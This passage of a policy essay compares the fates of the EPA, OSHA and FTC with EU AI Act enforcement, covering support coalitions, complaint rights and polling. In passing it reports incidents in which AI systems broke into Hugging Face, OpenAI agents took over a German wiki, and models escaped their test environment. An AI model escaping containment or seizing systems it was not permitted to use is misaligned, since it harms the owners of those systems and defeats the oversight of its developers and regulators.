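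In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) and *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Moran argued instead that the FTC had been doing what Congress wanted until Congress changed its mind. In the early 1970s, the senators who led the consumer subcommittee had pushed for most of the policies that later caused outrage. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the agency was too slow.

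After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before, and average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Weingast and Moran measured members' views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives members of Congress for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

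Weingast and Moran also checked whether the FTC followed the subcommittee in ordinary years. Between 1964 and 1976, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer credit law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small shops, when the members' scores were higher. They concluded that a new committee used the 1979 hearings to reverse its predecessor's policy.

Two critics replied to Weingast and Moran's essay in *Regulation*, the magazine that had published it. Paul Chassy objected that the scores are a crude measure, since the new subcommittee chairman had a low score but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy also attributed the fall in small-shop cases to a change of FTC chairman, and the fall in consumer cases to the agency's switch from individual cases to general rules. Robert Katzmann pointed out that the study ignored the House and that business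 lobbying and public attitudes to regulation had changed in the same years. Weingast and Moran answered that officials do take the initiative, but that only initiatives that please the relevant members' constituents survive.

Their own figures give Katzmann some support. The subcommittee's average was still 57 in 1977, after the new members had taken their seats, so much of the fall came later. The test of the FTC's cases also stops in 1976, before the confrontation. It shows that the agency followed its overseers, so a change of overseers is a plausible cause of the reversal, but the test can't rule out other causes.

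Similar conduct was safe in 1974 and dangerous in 1979 because the committee had changed. The choice of rule also mattered, since the change in committee can't explain why a friendly newspaper turned against the children's advertising proposal in March 1978, or why the funeral rule survived under the same committee.

### What carries over to frontier AI

| | EPA | OSHA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main early targets | Large cities and industrial polluters | Employers of every size | Whole industries, through new rules |
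| Nature of the breaches | Serious and easy to see | Often clear but minor | Disputed, under rules still being written |
| Congress | Supportive | Divided, with early pressure from small firms | Supportive, then hostile |
| Result | More legal powers | Exemptions for small firms | Brief shutdown and new limits |

Going after large offenders worked for the EPA, but the FTC lost to cereal makers and broadcasters, which were also large, and eventually beat funeral directors, who were small and numerous. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the results. A large company seems to be a good target mainly when the public can easily see what it did wrong.

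There are too few frontier model providers for anything like the Wyoming revolt, and hardly any European legislator has one as a local employer. But the AI Act also contains the high-risk rules, which will apply to many ordinary companies from December 2027. National authorities will mostly enforce those rules. If they fine small firms over paperwork, legislators could reopen the whole Act, as they did with the Digital Omnibus, and the AI Office could not prevent it.

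The advantage of pursuing clear breaches carries over well to AI rules. A missing training-data summary or an unreported serious incident is easy to explain, like a plant discharging cyanide. A dispute over whether a risk assessment was adequate would look more like the children's advertising case, in which the FTC had to defend its own judgement. The AI Office has one advantage over the FTC, because Parliament and the Council adopted the duties themselves. A provider can object to the Office's interpretation, but it can't easily claim that officials invented the rule.

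Public support is harder to compare, because people could see and smell polluted rivers, whereas most Europeans have never noticed any harm from a frontier model. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in may change that, but the AI Office can't rely on them.

European legislators would find it harder to do what Congress did. The AI Act has no expiry date, so there is no equivalent of the FTC's authorisation bill, and the annual EU budget can't exempt companies from the law. Parliament and the Council can normally amend the Act only if the Commission proposes a change, and because the Commission is also the enforcer, it would have to propose limits on its own powers. It might do so under pressure from governments, but a hostile committee in Parliament could not force it to. A loss of staff like OSHA's is the more realistic danger, since the budget could leave the AI Office too small to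 use its powers.

A change of legislators is still a risk for long cases. The FTC began its rulemakings under one group of senators and had to defend them before another. If the Commission fined a provider at the end of 2027 and the courts took until early 2035 to decide, as in the earlier example, Europeans would have elected two new Parliaments by then.

Of these cases, Armco's applies least to European enforcement against American AI providers. Armco complained to a president who needed the votes of people who wanted clean water, and a report in an American newspaper could embarrass him. An American AI provider can also complain to the president, but he doesn't need European votes, and a similar report in the European press would do him little harm.

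## Building groups that defend the rules

The FTC kept its basic powers in 1980 largely because unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people campaigned for it. Rules for frontier models have fewer natural supporters, since hardly anyone has a direct stake in how OpenAI tests a model. But a law can also create supporters after it passes, by changing which groups are organised and what they stand to lose. Those groups then affect whether the law lasts, a process political scientists call policy feedback.

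Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks and used the money to cut rates. Most taxpayers gained a little, but no industry had reorganised itself around the simpler code, and Congress gradually added new breaks. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept out new airlines, and carriers bought aircraft and built hub airports expecting to choose their own routes. Some airlines that had relied on the old system went bankrupt. When critics later called for regulation to return, few companies still wanted it.

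Patashnik concludes that a reform is safest when it breaks up the old interest groups and leads companies to make investments that would lose value if legislators reversed it. Its popularity when it passes matters much less. The AI Act won't break up the frontier model providers, so on this theory its survival depends on who makes investments that rely on it.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) found that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics by giving them income, free time and something to protect. The AI Act pays nobody, and people who benefit from a provider's careful testing will probably never know it. Patashnik and Julian Zelizer warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that laws often fail to produce supporters because of weak design, poor institutional support or bad timing.

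### Companies that have paid to comply

A company that has spent money on compliance has a reason to want its competitors to spend it too. Viscusi thought this was true of large textile firms. In frontier AI, the signatories of the Code of Practice are the obvious companies to have this motive, but none appears to have publicly asked the AI Office to act against Meta or any other company outside the Code.

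The closest thing to such a request came from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The day after the Commission published the Code, the association complained that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. It was arguing for a lighter Code, not for action against companies that refused to sign. It could hardly have asked the Commission to pursue Meta, since it represents Meta as well as Google.

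The signatories' investment is also fairly small. Frontier model providers were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed, so most of that spending would keep its value if legislators repealed the Act. The main benefit of signing is easier treatment, which the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls "streamlined compliance". Signatories therefore have a larger stake in a friendly regulator than in strict rules.

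Providers also had some power over the text of the Code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that some in the EU judged the Code's success by who signed it, which let providers weaken it by threatening not to sign.

Enforcement could give signatories a better reason to support the rules. For example, if the AI Office fined a company outside the Code for publishing no training-data summary, signatories that had published one would benefit from having complied. So far, though, the only providers known to have received individual questions are two signatories. American providers might stay silent even then, because asking the EU to punish an American rival would annoy the US government.

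Small European technology firms have been more outspoken. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents them, criticised Europe's "silence" after the July incident. It argued that "self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification", and that verification is what an enforcement authority is for. But most of the statement was a request for security guidance and public money for European models. The Alliance's website also hosts its *Joint Letter*, which asks the Commission to delay the high-risk rules. Small firms seem to want their suppliers regulated strictly while their own obligations are delayed. Their support is useful to the AI Office, which supervises those suppliers, but they would not defend the whole Act.

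A law also creates jobs for people who then have an interest in keeping it. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, which has produced a large profession across Europe. The GPAI rules have created only a small group of this kind, made up of the lawyers, evaluators and EU representatives whom a few dozen providers hire.

### Campaign groups and their right to complain

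noyb could keep its cases against Meta alive through years of delay because the GDPR gives complainants rights of their own. A group with rights like these has a permanent stake in the law, and it doesn't need the regulator's goodwill to use them.

The AI Act gives campaigners much weaker rights to complain. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, anyone can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. A campaign group that thinks a frontier model provider has tested its model badly can write to the Office or to newspapers, but it cannot file a formal complaint. Whether the Office starts with dialogue or an early fine, campaigners have no way to make it continue if it loses interest.

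Campaigners have defended the Act anyway. In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi and its allies described the Act's safeguards as part of an approach based on fundamental rights and consumer protection. Forty-three associations backed the letter, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission*. Before the final negotiations on the Omnibus, rights and consumer organisations protested again in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, accusing the Commission of ignoring basic democratic procedures.

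They did not prevent the delay to the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that matters most to many rights groups. The GPAI duties survived, but their keenest supporters are different organisations, mostly concerned with AI safety. The AI Office can't assume that people who campaign against biased recruitment software will also campaign for evaluations of AI models' hacking ability.

Fines seem to help campaigners make their case. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) called the decision proof that the DSA "can bite". EDRi used the fine to argue against the Commission's simplification agenda and to ask for more staff and more enforcement, though it also complained that the fine came "very late". This is evidence that a fine encourages existing supporters, but whether it recruits new ones is unknown.

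### Customers who build on the models

Downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build products on another provider's model, are the only outside group with a formal right to complain about model providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about documentation, copyright policies, incident reporting and risk assessment. Complainants must show that they qualify, give their reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

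Companies that have built their products on a model are, in principle, the kind of supporter that Patashnik's theory calls for. They lose money if the documentation is wrong or the model is insecure, so they have a commercial reason to want the rules enforced.

Complaining to the AI Office is risky because the channel isn't anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused provider can read the file when it defends itself. The Commission also keeps the file's personal data for ten years after closing it. A small company that depends on one provider for its main product would probably switch providers before complaining.

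The Office could encourage complaints by acting on an early one. It could also open a case on its own initiative after several customers reported the same fault, so that no single company appeared to have prompted it. The complaints channel covers only providers that have placed models on the EU market, so it would be of little use against an accident with a model that a provider has never released.

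### The reaction to the summer incidents

On 18 May, before the July incidents, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They came from the centre-left, the Greens and the centre-right, and included Benifei and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in von der Leyen's party.

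Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog was partly about the law depending on what companies choose to disclose. A later incident strengthened the complaint. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

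The July open letter asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". According to CERNAI, an AI research centre at the University of Pavia, its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of Parliament. Touzet told Soares that the organisers wanted the message on record before the first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact.

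The November letter went to the leaders of the member states instead of the Commission. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, wrote it with Russell and the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They wanted full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results, and to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. They argued that these measures would benefit European companies, which looks like an attempt to win over the businesses that had asked for a delay in 2025.

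The incidents mobilised industry too. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, many of the largest American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. An accident therefore gives a law's supporters an opening, but companies that already have lobbyists can use the same weeks to protect themselves.

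The reaction in Washington crossed party lines. A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". Although Bessent wasn't endorsing European fines, his remark would make it harder for the administration to present a penalty over this incident as an attack on American innovation. Regulators did not have this advantage when they fined X and Google.

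### What voters want

Polls show broad support for AI rules in the US and Europe, but most were conducted before the incidents, and few cover enforcement.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% speed |
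| Pew Research Center, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is the bigger worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% said not far enough |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Do you trust the EU to regulate AI effectively? The same question covered the United States and China | Median of 53% trusted the EU and 37% the United States |
| Eurobarometer, 2024 | More than 26,000 people in the EU | Does AI in the workplace need careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency? | 84% agreed |

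The questions in the table are paraphrases. Gallup's is the most informative because people had to choose between rules and speed. But slower development is an abstract drawback, and support may fall once the drawback is concrete, as it did among drivers who wanted clean air until the EPA proposed parking surcharges. The Eurobarometer question is about employers rather than model providers, and it is hard to disagree with. None of the four questions mentions fines.

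Support also protects a law only if politicians think it moves votes, and the November 2026 elections in the United States gave mixed evidence on that. The Financial Times cited voter surveys that attributed part of the Democrats' victory to concern about AI and data centres, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because voters can tell a pollster that they worry about AI and still vote mainly on other issues.

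Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that pro-safety groups did well. This may matter more than the voting itself, because candidates will find it easier to support AI rules if they conclude that the industry's money won't defeat them. Transformer thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

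However, the campaign was mostly about issues other than frontier model safety. WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties talking about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI Act's duties for frontier model providers do little about the first two. European politicians who take the American result as a reason to defend those duties would be relying on voters who were mostly angry about other issues.

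### Doing nothing and losing in court

If the AI Office appears to do nothing after a serious incident, it may lose the support of politicians before that of campaigners. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability law, and other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act. Legislators who lose confidence in the AI Office may therefore turn to writing new rules, which would mean reopening the Act. A New York Times article that Uuk summarises already describes the Act as a cautionary tale.

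Committed campaign groups are more patient. EDRi waited two years for the DSA fine on X and then defended the law. noyb spent years attacking Ireland's slowness without turning against the GDPR, but it had complaints to pursue in the meantime. Groups that want action on frontier models have only open letters, which can't keep members or funders interested indefinitely.

The harm a failed case did to supporters would depend on why it failed. If judges annulled a fine because the Office had handled the evidence badly, campaigners could blame the Office and ask for more staff. If judges held that the Act doesn't cover testing before release, the law's defenders would find that it didn't do what they had been telling the public it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has admitted seeing models escape their test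 environment in late May and letting the evaluation run. Damning facts like these would make it look worse if the law turned out not to apply.

The Office can lose support within months if it stays silent, whereas a final defeat in court would probably take years. Opening formal proceedings therefore makes political sense even if the legal outcome is doubtful, because it shows supporters that something is happening and does not commit the Commission to anything. But it also raises expectations. If the Commission later closed the case without explaining what the companies had changed, the people who had asked for action would have good reason to think the Commission had only meant to placate them.
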